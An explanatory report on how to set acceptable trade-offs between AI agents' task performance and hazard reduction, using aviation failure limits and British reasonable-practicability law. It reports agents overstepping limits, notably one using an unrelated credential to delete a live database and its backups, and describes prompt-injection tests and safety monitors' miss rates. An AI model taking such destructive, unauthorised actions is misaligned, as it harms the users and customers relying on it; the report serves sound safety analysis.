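# Setting acceptable trade-offs between task performance and hazard reduction in AI agents

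## What a safeguard costs an agent and how the exchange is stated

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, such as editing files, buying things or sending messages. A safeguard is anything people add to an agent to make harmful actions rarer, such as extra training, an instruction, a filter, a permission rule or a human check. Safeguards usually prevent some useful actions as well. Setting an acceptable trade-off means deciding how much useful work to give up for a given reduction in harm. Engineers and regulators made such decisions about railways, cockpit alarms and medical devices long before anyone made them about AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

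Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The model takes an instruction and writes a command. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, work through many steps with uncertain outcomes and act on its environment, all "with little to no human oversight". A person can reject a chatbot's bad advice after reading it, but an agent can delete the wrong files before anyone reviews the command.

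### An agent that deletes files

In a hypothetical example, a company pays monthly for cloud storage that its staff have filled over the years with test exports, old logs and extra copies of slide decks. It gives an agent a standing instruction to find and delete files nobody uses. Nearly everything the agent finds is junk, but a file that nobody has opened for three years may be the only copy of a signed contract, and its name, size and date may look a lot like those of the junk. The company therefore adds a second program that checks each deletion before it runs and either allows it or stops it and puts it on a list for an employee.

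The company in this example is invented, but a similar incident happened in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what happened at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on an Anthropic model, was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. The cloud provider later restored the data, but until then some rental companies could not find the records of customers arriving to pick up their cars.

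*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a smaller version of the same accident. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code received a loosely worded request to clean up a directory of five files and deleted all five, including an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's credentials. The automatic scorer still recorded a success because the junk was gone. Task performance (how much of the assigned work an agent completes correctly, usually the share of tasks completed) therefore needs to be measured separately from harm, since a single run can score well on one and very badly on the other.

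### The four outcomes of a check

A deletion is either legitimate or harmful, and the check either passes it or stops it.

| | The check passes the deletion | The check stops the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The file is junk | Correct pass: the company gets its space back | False block: the junk stays, or waits for an employee |
| The file is the only copy of a contract | Missed hazard: the contract is gone | Correct stop: the contract survives |

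Many checks estimate how likely each deletion is to do harm and stop any deletion whose score exceeds a threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, the check saves more contracts but also blocks the deletion of more junk, because some junk scores as high as some contracts. Raising the threshold has the reverse effect. As long as the scores of junk and contracts overlap, no threshold can save every contract and still let the agent delete all the junk.

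Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a real check, which examines the coding agent's commands before they run. A fast filter, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower review then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. With both running, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (Misses could hardly have fallen, since the review can release an action the filter stopped but never sees the ones it passed. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine of them.)

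Whether that was a good exchange depends on how common dangerous actions are. If they make up one action in a thousand, then over 10,000 actions the slower review spares about 810 harmless ones and lets through about one more dangerous one. If dangerous actions are ten times as common, it lets through about ten more of them and spares nearly the same number of harmless ones.

*Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, distinguishes two ways to improve yes-or-no decisions. One is to make the check more accurate, and the other is to move the threshold to get a better balance between true finds and false alarms. The storage company could make its check more accurate by letting it look up whether a second copy of a file exists. Junk and contracts would then get more distinct scores, and both kinds of error could fall. Clearer rules can have the same effect. *Decision Models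 as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that explicit policy boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms.

There is probably a good deal of room to reduce false blocks. *StepGuard* (2026) sorts 575 errors of one check on agents by cause, and 43.6% of the false blocks were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A clean-up agent uses a sensitive tool constantly. Misses had no single dominant cause in that analysis. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own check, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An instruction like "Delete the files nobody uses" can easily lead to this mistake, because it authorises deletion without specifying how much.

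### Hazard, harm and the rate

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from harm. Electropedia, an online vocabulary of technical standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013) and harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment (*harm*, 2013). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* has a wider list of harms for AI, which includes disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The wider list suits agents better because an agent can cause harm without damaging anyone's property, for example by publishing customer records.

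For the storage company, the hazard is an agent with permission to delete in folders that hold sole copies. The harm is the result of losing one, perhaps a lawsuit that the company can no longer defend. The harmful act comes between the two. It is an action by the agent that breaks a stated safety condition, such as "never delete the only copy of a contract", whether or not the agent completes its task. Testers mostly count harmful acts, because the harm may come months later or not at all. The deletion at PocketOS was a harmful act even though the company got its data back.

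The hazard rate is the share of runs, tasks or operating hours in which a harmful act occurs. The figure means little without its unit. An agent that takes a thousand actions a night and commits one harmful act per thousand actions will average one a night, even though the rate sounds low.

### The curve and the exchange rate

The trade-off can be shown on a graph with the hazard rate on the horizontal axis and task performance on the vertical axis. Without a check, the storage agent deletes nearly all the junk and occasionally a contract, so it sits at the top right. A check that blocks every deletion sits at the bottom left, because the company loses no contracts but recovers no space. A third check blocks a deletion unless it finds a second copy of the file. The agent still deletes most of the junk, except files that exist only once, and keeps nearly all the contracts. This puts it well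 to the left of the unchecked agent and only slightly below it. A line from the bottom left corner through the other two points rises steeply and then flattens.

That line is a trade-off curve, which shows the best task performance attainable at each hazard rate with the available safeguards. A rule against deleting very large files would block much of the agent's work and protect few contracts, because contracts are small files. The rule lies below the curve because another safeguard gives the same hazard rate with less lost work, so even a very cautious company should drop it. A new safeguard can also raise the curve. If the agent moves files into a recoverable trash folder for a month before they disappear, the company gets its space back a little later, but most mistakes become reversible. Measurement can show whether a safeguard is on the curve, but it can't settle disagreements about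 which point on the curve to choose.

Choosing a trade-off between task performance and hazard reduction requires an exchange rate, the number of lost task completions a decision-maker will accept to prevent one harmful act of a given severity. Medical statisticians use the term in much the same way. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as the number of false positives that are worth one true positive. Their example is a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, and so should biopsy any patient whose risk is above one in ten. The same arithmetic sets the threshold for a check that blocks an agent's actions. If the decision-maker would give up N completions to prevent one harmful act, and each false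 block loses exactly one completion, the check should stop any action whose chance of being harmful exceeds 1/(N + 1).

In practice a false block often loses less than a completion. Anthropic's check returns a refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job, so the typical price is one retry. For that reason it is better to count the completions themselves, with and without the safeguard, on the same set of tasks:

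measured cost per harm prevented = (completions without the safeguard − completions with it) ÷ (harmful acts without it − harmful acts with it)

The exchange rate is how much task performance the company is willing to give up for a given reduction in hazard, and the measured cost is how much it actually gives up. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes a similar distinction for human lives. It distinguishes the value of preventing a fatality, a benchmark for appraising proposals, from the cost of preventing a fatality by a particular measure, and accepts that the two may differ widely. For the storage company, a safeguard is worth having when its measured cost is below the exchange rate. That cost should be measured against the next weaker setting of the check, because a very strict check can look worthwhile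 on average when compared with no check at all, even if the last increase in strictness lost a lot of work and prevented almost no harm.

### Three forms of decision rule

A rule for accepting or refusing risk can take one of three forms. It can set an exchange rate between performance and hazard. It can set a fixed limit, which is a hazard rate the agent may not exceed however much performance it would gain. Or it can require the agent or safeguard to be no worse than what it replaces.

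A fixed limit guarantees everyone a minimum of protection that nobody can bargain away for someone else's benefit. Claude Code has something like a limit of zero for certain acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's check is designed never to approve an action that sends code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. HSE objects that relying on limits alone often leads regulators to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, at disproportionate cost.

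An exchange rate between task performance and harm concentrates performance losses where they prevent the most harm, and it requires someone to state what a harm is worth. Its weakness, according to HSE, is that it sets no upper limit on risk, so almost any hazard rate is acceptable if the work is valuable enough.

A "no worse" rule compares a new system with something people already live with, so it doesn't require putting a value on harm. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* gives the French version for guided transport, under which a new system must be "globally at least as good" as any equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that the total counts, so a new railway may be worse in one respect if it is better in others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that UN regulators adopted a rule of this form in June 2026, requiring automated driving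 to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

Whether a safeguard counts as an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic describes its 17% miss rate as a large improvement for someone who runs the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company later had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's commands, and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check caught 89% of the same ones. But the testers had no files of their own at stake, which may have made them quicker to approve. Careless reviewers would also be a less demanding standard than the UN's competent driver.

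HSE also lists three criteria, but its third is to require state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE points out that this would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. Its framework combines all three criteria. A company can also combine rules, for instance by setting a fixed limit on lost contracts and an exchange rate for lost slide decks.

### What can be lost besides completed tasks

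Uncompleted tasks are the easiest loss to count. When Claude Code runs with no user present, it terminates after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, leaving the task unfinished. Safeguards can also cause losses that don't affect the completion rate. An agent that waits until Monday for an employee's approval still finishes the job, but more slowly, and whether the delay matters depends on how full the disk is. Anthropic's check uses extra computation on each action it examines, which costs money even though the company has stopped charging most of its subscribers for it.

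Safeguards that rely on human approval take up people's attention, and they become less effective when frequent prompts wear people out. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The last kind of loss is scope, the range of work the agent is allowed to do. The storage company might bar the agent from the legal department's folders. The agent's completion rate wouldn't drop, because nobody would assign it tasks there any more, but junk would keep piling up in those folders. HSE counts losses of convenience and choice among the real costs of a safety measure, although they have no price.

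### The order of the steps

Anyone settling these questions for a real agent can take them in order. The first is which hazards get a fixed limit. For the rest, someone must decide how much performance to give up for a given reduction in hazard, and the British test of reasonable practicability is a long-established way of deciding this. Aviation's experience with false alarms can help in setting the threshold of a check, and the rules for medical devices show how to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. The next step is to measure task performance and hazard rate on the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and then how much each safeguard hinders the agent. Those figures make it possible to calculate an exchange rate for an agent in use, such as the one that clears the company's storage. The last steps are to check whether the tests can support the limit, and to decide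 who sets the exchange rate and when it should change.

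## Deciding which hazards get a fixed limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, has long used severity to decide which hazards to cap. Its revised rule, *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024), limits how often serious failures may happen, regardless of how much money a less careful design would save. It sets no limit on failures that only inconvenience passengers.

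### One in a billion per flight hour

A companion circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains one accepted way to comply. It defines a "failure condition" as a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or people. Each failure condition belongs to one of five severity classes, and conditions in more severe classes must be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
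|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

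From minor upwards, each step in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The probability is an average, which designers calculate by predicting how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type and dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The word "about" leaves some room, since the FAA may accept a calculated figure of up to twice the limit for major conditions and three times the limit for the two worst classes.

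The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde. British officials in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems were responsible for a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Adding up every possible failure to compare it with that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

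(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are rough. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours. By Vincent's account, regulators tightened this to one per ten million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones, so a factor of four in the limit was a policy choice.

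The assumption of 100 conditions matters just as much. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition exactly at its limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. A hundred of them would produce about nine accidents, and 300 would produce about 27. We can therefore infer little about overall safety from a limit on one kind of failure unless we also know roughly how many kinds there are. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because aircraft designed with them have had an acceptable safety record, and it says the numbers are not accident-rate goals.

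The FAA rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive. There are narrow exceptions, such as failures that are physically implausible. Failures that designers can't show to be independent count as one, so two pumps with the same manufacturing defect don't count as backups for each other.

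The FAA sets no probability requirement for some cabin safety equipment used in evacuations. Too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### Flying with broken equipment

The caps still allow trade-offs. The FAA rule requires designers to eliminate hidden failures, such as a failed backup valve that triggers no warning light, only "as far as practical". Where that isn't practical, they must minimise the time a failure can stay hidden.

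The minimum equipment list gives airlines more flexibility by naming the items that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains that not every flight needs every item. An aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions can fly without working de-icing equipment, and one that won't fly at night may not need a landing light. Any item that affects airworthiness must work unless it is on the list, and the list never includes wings, engines or landing gear.

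Most listed items have a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day someone finds the fault, and some have a deadline of their own. An airline can set a shorter deadline than the one in the master list for its type of aircraft, but not a longer one. The deadline matters because the caps apply to averages. Suppose a broken item makes some failure condition ten times as likely. In a year of steady flying, leaving it broken for 10 days raises the average probability for the year by about 25%, and leaving it broken for 120 days roughly quadruples it.

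The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also asks what would happen if something else failed during that time. In general, the broken item and the worst further failure must not together cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Exceptions need a numerical analysis. In EASA's model entries for autopilots, the conditions get stricter as fewer backups remain. A commercial aircraft may leave with only one of its autopilots working. It may also leave with none working, but then the repair deadline is shorter, the operator must have considered the extra work for the crew, and a pilot flying alone must fly under visual flight rules.

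The storage company could write a list like this for its agent. If the program that checks deletions goes down, the agent might keep working for up to three nights, provided it only moves files to a recoverable trash folder and stays out of the legal department's folders. The company would still get most of the clean-up done without accepting an open-ended rise in the hazard rate.

### Limits on the risk to a person

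Aviation limits apply to equipment, whereas HSE's workplace framework starts from the person at risk and divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the tolerable region, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a test that involves weighing costs. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is small enough that HSE doesn't usually ask for further reduction.

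HSE gives boundaries for the risk of death:

| Boundary | Annual risk of death for an individual |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A limit on individual risk alone could miss such an accident, because it could kill many people even if each person's risk is small.

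These limits are guidelines, and HSE says they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the annual death rate in mining and quarrying was about 1 in 14,600, far below the limit for workers. Most decisions therefore concern the tolerable region, where costs count. HSE can also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, a risk in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and their tenants bore the risk.

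### Is the last bit of safety worth any price?

The main objection to fixed limits is that they must be met no matter how much performance is lost. Say the storage company allows one lost contract a year, and its agent makes 1,000 deletions a night and loses two contracts a year. To meet the limit, the company would have to use the only available safeguard, which would save one contract a year by blocking half the deletions, or about 180,000. If the company normally gives up at most 10,000 deletions to save a contract, it would refuse the same safeguard for an agent that was already within the limit. It might save more contracts by spending what the safeguard would cost on better backups elsewhere.

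The most a company can lose by keeping to a fixed limit, though, is the whole value of the agent's work, because it can always switch the agent off. That loss is bearable when only a storage bill is at stake, but it might not be when a hospital depends on the agent, and HSE's exception for "exceptional reasons" leaves room for such cases. A fixed limit also caps the probability of a hazard without requiring it to be zero. The FAA's limit is about one in a billion, so nobody has to pay to eliminate the remaining risk, which would presumably be the most expensive step.

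A better reason for fixed limits is that they make self-serving calculation harder. The company that profits from an agent's work often also estimates how dangerous the agent is, and estimates of rare harms can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose a safeguard really gives up 5,000 deletions for each contract it saves. If the company is willing to give up 10,000 deletions to save a contract, it should adopt the safeguard. But if it underestimates the number of contracts at risk by a factor of ten, the safeguard seems to give up 50,000 deletions per contract, and the company turns it down. If someone else sets a limit in advance, the company can't excuse a high hazard rate by pointing to the value of the work.

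A developer can still understate the hazard rate so that its agent meets the fixed limit. The FAA partly addresses this problem by not accepting a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. The ban on catastrophic single failures also helps, because an inspector can often check compliance from the design without relying on probability estimates. A fixed limit probably works best alongside a design rule like this.

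The objection to fixed limits is most convincing for moderate, repairable harms, where a limit would forbid sensible trade-offs and give people little protection. It is weaker for permanent harm, and weaker still when the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the agent's work. Applying this distinction requires some way to grade agents' actions.

### Severity classes for agent actions

Several papers from 2026 propose such grades. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, rates each run by the worst thing the agent did, on a scale of seven levels:

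| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | Tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| 3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| 4 | An action that reached another party or shared data |
| 5 | An action that expanded someone's access |
| 6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

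He graded 410 runs in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. The runs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Three of the four models did nothing harmful even without a defence. With the fourth, GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 40% of runs in one test, and removing dangerous tools such as email reduced the benchmark's success rate to 0%. But in one of the runs without those tools, the agent had put the attacker's address on a calendar invitation, a level 4 action that the benchmark didn't count. A different defence reduced successful attacks from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs that reached level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. Those counts are too small to show that the defence makes severe acts more likely. But a single success rate can fall while the worst harms stay the same or increase, so a limit should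 apply to a class of harm.

Monitoring a limit also requires a reliable way to grade severity. Three language models' grades for a sample of the runs mostly matched those from Owiredu-Ashley's program, but all three models graded every level 6 chain as level 4.

The scale rates actions by their kind and whom they reach, and largely ignores content. In the simulated drive, which has no way to restore files, deleting an old test export and deleting the only copy of a contract are both level 3 when they advance an attacker's goal. An unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider is level 4, though most companies would rather send one than lose a contract. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives more weight to content and context. Its dimensions include how harmful the action is in itself, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how much else depends on the affected system. For reversibility,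 it covers both whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the consequences. At PocketOS, the provider restored the database, but that couldn't undo the trouble for rental companies that had customers waiting.

*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and also labels whether the harm affects the user, a third party, the system's owner or the public. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds whether anyone could detect the failure before it does harm, but describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

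*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) comes closest to a fixed limit. It divides actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents. Internal notes are reversible, but messages to customers are hard to take back. Each agent has a list of permitted actions and a list of prohibited ones. A prohibition is easier to enforce than a maximum rate because software can refuse the action without estimating a probability.

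### Which acts of the storage agent to cap

Owiredu-Ashley's scale ranks harmful acts without saying how often each may happen, so the storage company would have to choose its own limits. It could sort the agent's possible harmful acts like this:

| Harmful act | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a wanted file to the trash folder | Yes, for a month | An employee, briefly | Exchange rate |
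| Losing the only copy of a slide deck | No, but someone can remake it | The company | Exchange rate |
| Losing the only copy of a signed contract | Usually not | The company, perhaps the other party | Fixed limit |
| Losing customers' records | Rarely in full | Customers | Stricter fixed limit |
| Sharing a folder with an outsider | Not once someone has copied it | Customers and staff | No permission |
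| Deleting backups or emptying the trash early | No | Anyone who needs the files | No permission |

Permanence alone doesn't justify a fixed limit. A deleted slide deck may be gone for good, but replacing it would take a few days' work at most, and the company that does the work also benefits from the tidier storage. A lost contract could cost far more than the agent will ever save. Customers have a stronger claim to protection than the company because they get nothing from the clean-up and never agreed to the risk. Their position is similar to that of the public in HSE's framework.

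The agent should be banned outright from sharing folders and deleting backups. It doesn't need to do either, so the ban has almost no effect on task performance. Deleting backups is also the closest of these hazards to a catastrophic single failure, because it makes every later mistake permanent. No single command should be able to delete a file along with its backups, as one did at PocketOS. If deleted files go to a trash folder, the agent doesn't need permission to delete anything permanently. Ordinary software can empty the folder after a month, so a contract is lost only if nobody notices it's missing in that time.

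The company could base the limit for contracts on the total loss it can bear, as the Concorde officials did. If it could bear losing one contract in ten years, the limit is one loss in 3,650 nightly runs, or one in 3.65 million deletions at 1,000 a night. For customers' records, it might borrow HSE's factor of ten and allow one loss in 36,500 runs. HSE chose that factor for deaths, so it is only a starting point here. Demonstrating such low rates by testing is a separate problem.

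### Where the aviation method breaks down

Agents have no equivalent of the flight hour, since an agent can do almost nothing in an hour or run thousands of commands. A rate per action can make a busy agent look safer than it is. A rate per deletion can mislead when comparing safeguards. For example, a check that blocks half of the harmless deletions and none of the harmful ones nearly doubles the hazard rate per deletion, although no more contracts are lost. Counting losses per run avoids this problem.

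*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from the probability of a harmful act at each step, *h*, and calculates the chance of at least one over *T* steps:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a harmful act, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 9.5% chance of at least one, and a task of 2,000 steps has about an 18% chance. (Under the paper's formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk, although the paper describes the increase as more than proportional.) Any limit on risk per run therefore needs a maximum run length, or the company will exceed the limit by giving the agent longer jobs. The formula also treats every step as equally dangerous, although some steps, such as listing folders, are clearly safer than others.

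Nobody has catalogued the ways an agent can fail. Vincent says that only a few aircraft-level conditions can lead to catastrophe, such as unrecoverable loss of control. Engineers can work backwards from these to the systems involved. An agent that can run any command on a company's computers has no such short list, so there is no sensible number to divide the total risk by. Restricting its tools helps. Owiredu-Ashley's simulated office has 24 tools, and only ten of them can change anything. Even there, an agent can use a harmless-looking tool to do what a forbidden one would have done, as it did with the calendar invitation.

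Attackers are a more serious problem for the averages. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events in its analysis, so its probabilities describe failures that nobody is trying to cause. An attacker may hide one instruction after another in the outside documents an agent reads until one works. A low hazard rate over a thousand ordinary nights is weak evidence that the agent will be safe on a night when this happens. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* similarly argues that attackers work to invalidate any historical estimate of the hazard. The company should guard against attackers by limiting what the agent can do, as with the bans on sharing folders and deleting backups.

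Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way. Suppose the agent wrongly selects a contract once in 1,000 runs, and the check misses one wrong selection in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the company loses a contract once in 100,000 runs. If both use the same model and misread the same instruction, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. By the FAA's standard, the two mistakes would count as a single failure until someone showed they were independent.

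The same applies across customers. If 10,000 companies use the agent and each stays within one lost contract in ten years, together they could lose an average of about 1,000 contracts a year. Those losses could be spread over the year or all happen in one night after a faulty update. Both cases can meet each company's own limit, so the developer needs a separate limit on losses that strike many customers at once, much as HSE has one for accidents that kill many people. The FAA expects at least an assessment of how any modification to a certified aircraft affects the safety analysis. A new version of the model is also a modification, and it can reach every customer on the same day.

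## Pricing a reduction in risk: the British test of reasonable practicability

Once the storage company has set its fixed limits, it still has to decide how much work to give up to reduce the remaining risk. British safety law has an explicit rule for such decisions, which comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a legal-advice charity, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that securing the roadway was not "reasonably practicable". In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide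 what this phrase meant.

Lord Justice Asquith answered that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and HSE still quotes his answer to its inspectors. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and escapes liability only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The sacrifice includes time and trouble, so slow or unfinished work counts as well as money.

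HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the judgment into a formula:

refuse the measure only if cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is the money value of the harm the measure is expected to prevent. The owner can refuse the measure only if its cost is more than the benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a factor of 1, since it recommends a measure only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. With a factor of 3, the owner must spend up to £3 to prevent £1 of expected harm.

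The courts may not always insist on such a large imbalance. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reports that in a later factory safety case, the justices required a disproportion that "need not be gross". But HSE and the rail regulator still use the stricter wording.

### The chemical plant

HSE illustrates the formula with a hypothetical chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over the plant's lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. To find the benefit of eliminating the risk, HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the value of preventing one, then by the annual chance, then by 25.

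| Casualties | Value of preventing one (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, even for an accident as bad as this one. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

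That is not much money for preventing 20 deaths, because the explosion will almost certainly never happen. If its rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company might have to spend about £930,000. A measure that only halved the original rate would have half the benefit, so the company might have to pay at most about £46,000 for it. HSE presents the method as a coarse way to screen measures, and leaves out inflation and discounting of future costs and benefits.

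### What preventing a death is worth now

The values in the table date from 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1,694,000 of this is the human cost of losing a life, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. With the new value, preventing the 20 deaths is worth £11,320 instead of £6,684. HSE now classifies injuries by days off work, so the other rows can't be updated directly. If every value had risen in the same proportion, the total benefit would be about £15,700, and the company might have to spend about £157,000.

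Other current figures are similar. UKOPA, Britain's association of onshore pipeline operators, adjusts HSE's 2001 benchmark for inflation in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) and gets about £2.5 million. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for a road death, in 2023 prices. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty about how often an accident will happen.

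Employers bear £111,200 of the cost of a fatal injury, about 5% of the total. An employer that counted only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on prevention. The British test corrects for this by requiring employers to count harm to workers, the public and the wider community.

### How large the factor should be

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from rules of thumb that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

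Organisations use widely different factors. Arup, an engineering consultancy, compared them in *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for the rail regulator and Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track. Two British railways use 3, a Canadian railway uses 3 to 8, and Britain's nuclear regulator suggests 10 for high risks. One energy operator uses 1 to 100, depending on the risk to an individual. Arup found no clear view within Network Rail of which factor was appropriate, except at level crossings. According to UKOPA, Ireland's energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2 and a robust justification for anything below 10.

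UKOPA recommends a figure of 10 to pipeline operators that have not set their own. Its worked examples, which use invented numbers, divide a measure's annual cost by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent each year and compare the result with £2.5 million.

| Pipeline | Measure | Annual cost | Cost per death prevented | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | Protective slabs | £3,125 | £8.58 million | 3.4 |
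| Suburban | More patrols | £2,700 | £10.23 million | 4.1 |
| Rural | Protective slabs | £9,375 | £25.35 million | 10.1 |
| Rural | Thicker pipe | £25,000 | £62.28 million | 24.9 |

The suburban operator can't refuse to act, because both ratios are well below 10. HSE would expect it to choose whichever option leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, even if another option is much cheaper. The rural operator can refuse the thicker pipe. The slabs are a borderline case, so UKOPA tells the operator to check that its assumptions err on the side of safety before it refuses the slabs.

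### Which performance losses count

A company that refuses a measure can count only certain losses as part of its cost. The rules come from HSE and from the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, in ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025). (SFAIRP stands for "so far as is reasonably practicable".)

| Loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A machine runs less efficiently because of a new guard | Yes |
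| Trains run more slowly and bring in less revenue | Yes |
| The plant shuts down solely to install the measure | Yes, but the firm should use planned shutdowns where it can |
| Production happens later instead of now | Only the cost of the delay |
| Passengers suffer inconvenience | No, unless the firm pays compensation |
| The firm chooses a more elaborate version than it needs | Not the extra cost |
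| The firm can't afford the measure | No |

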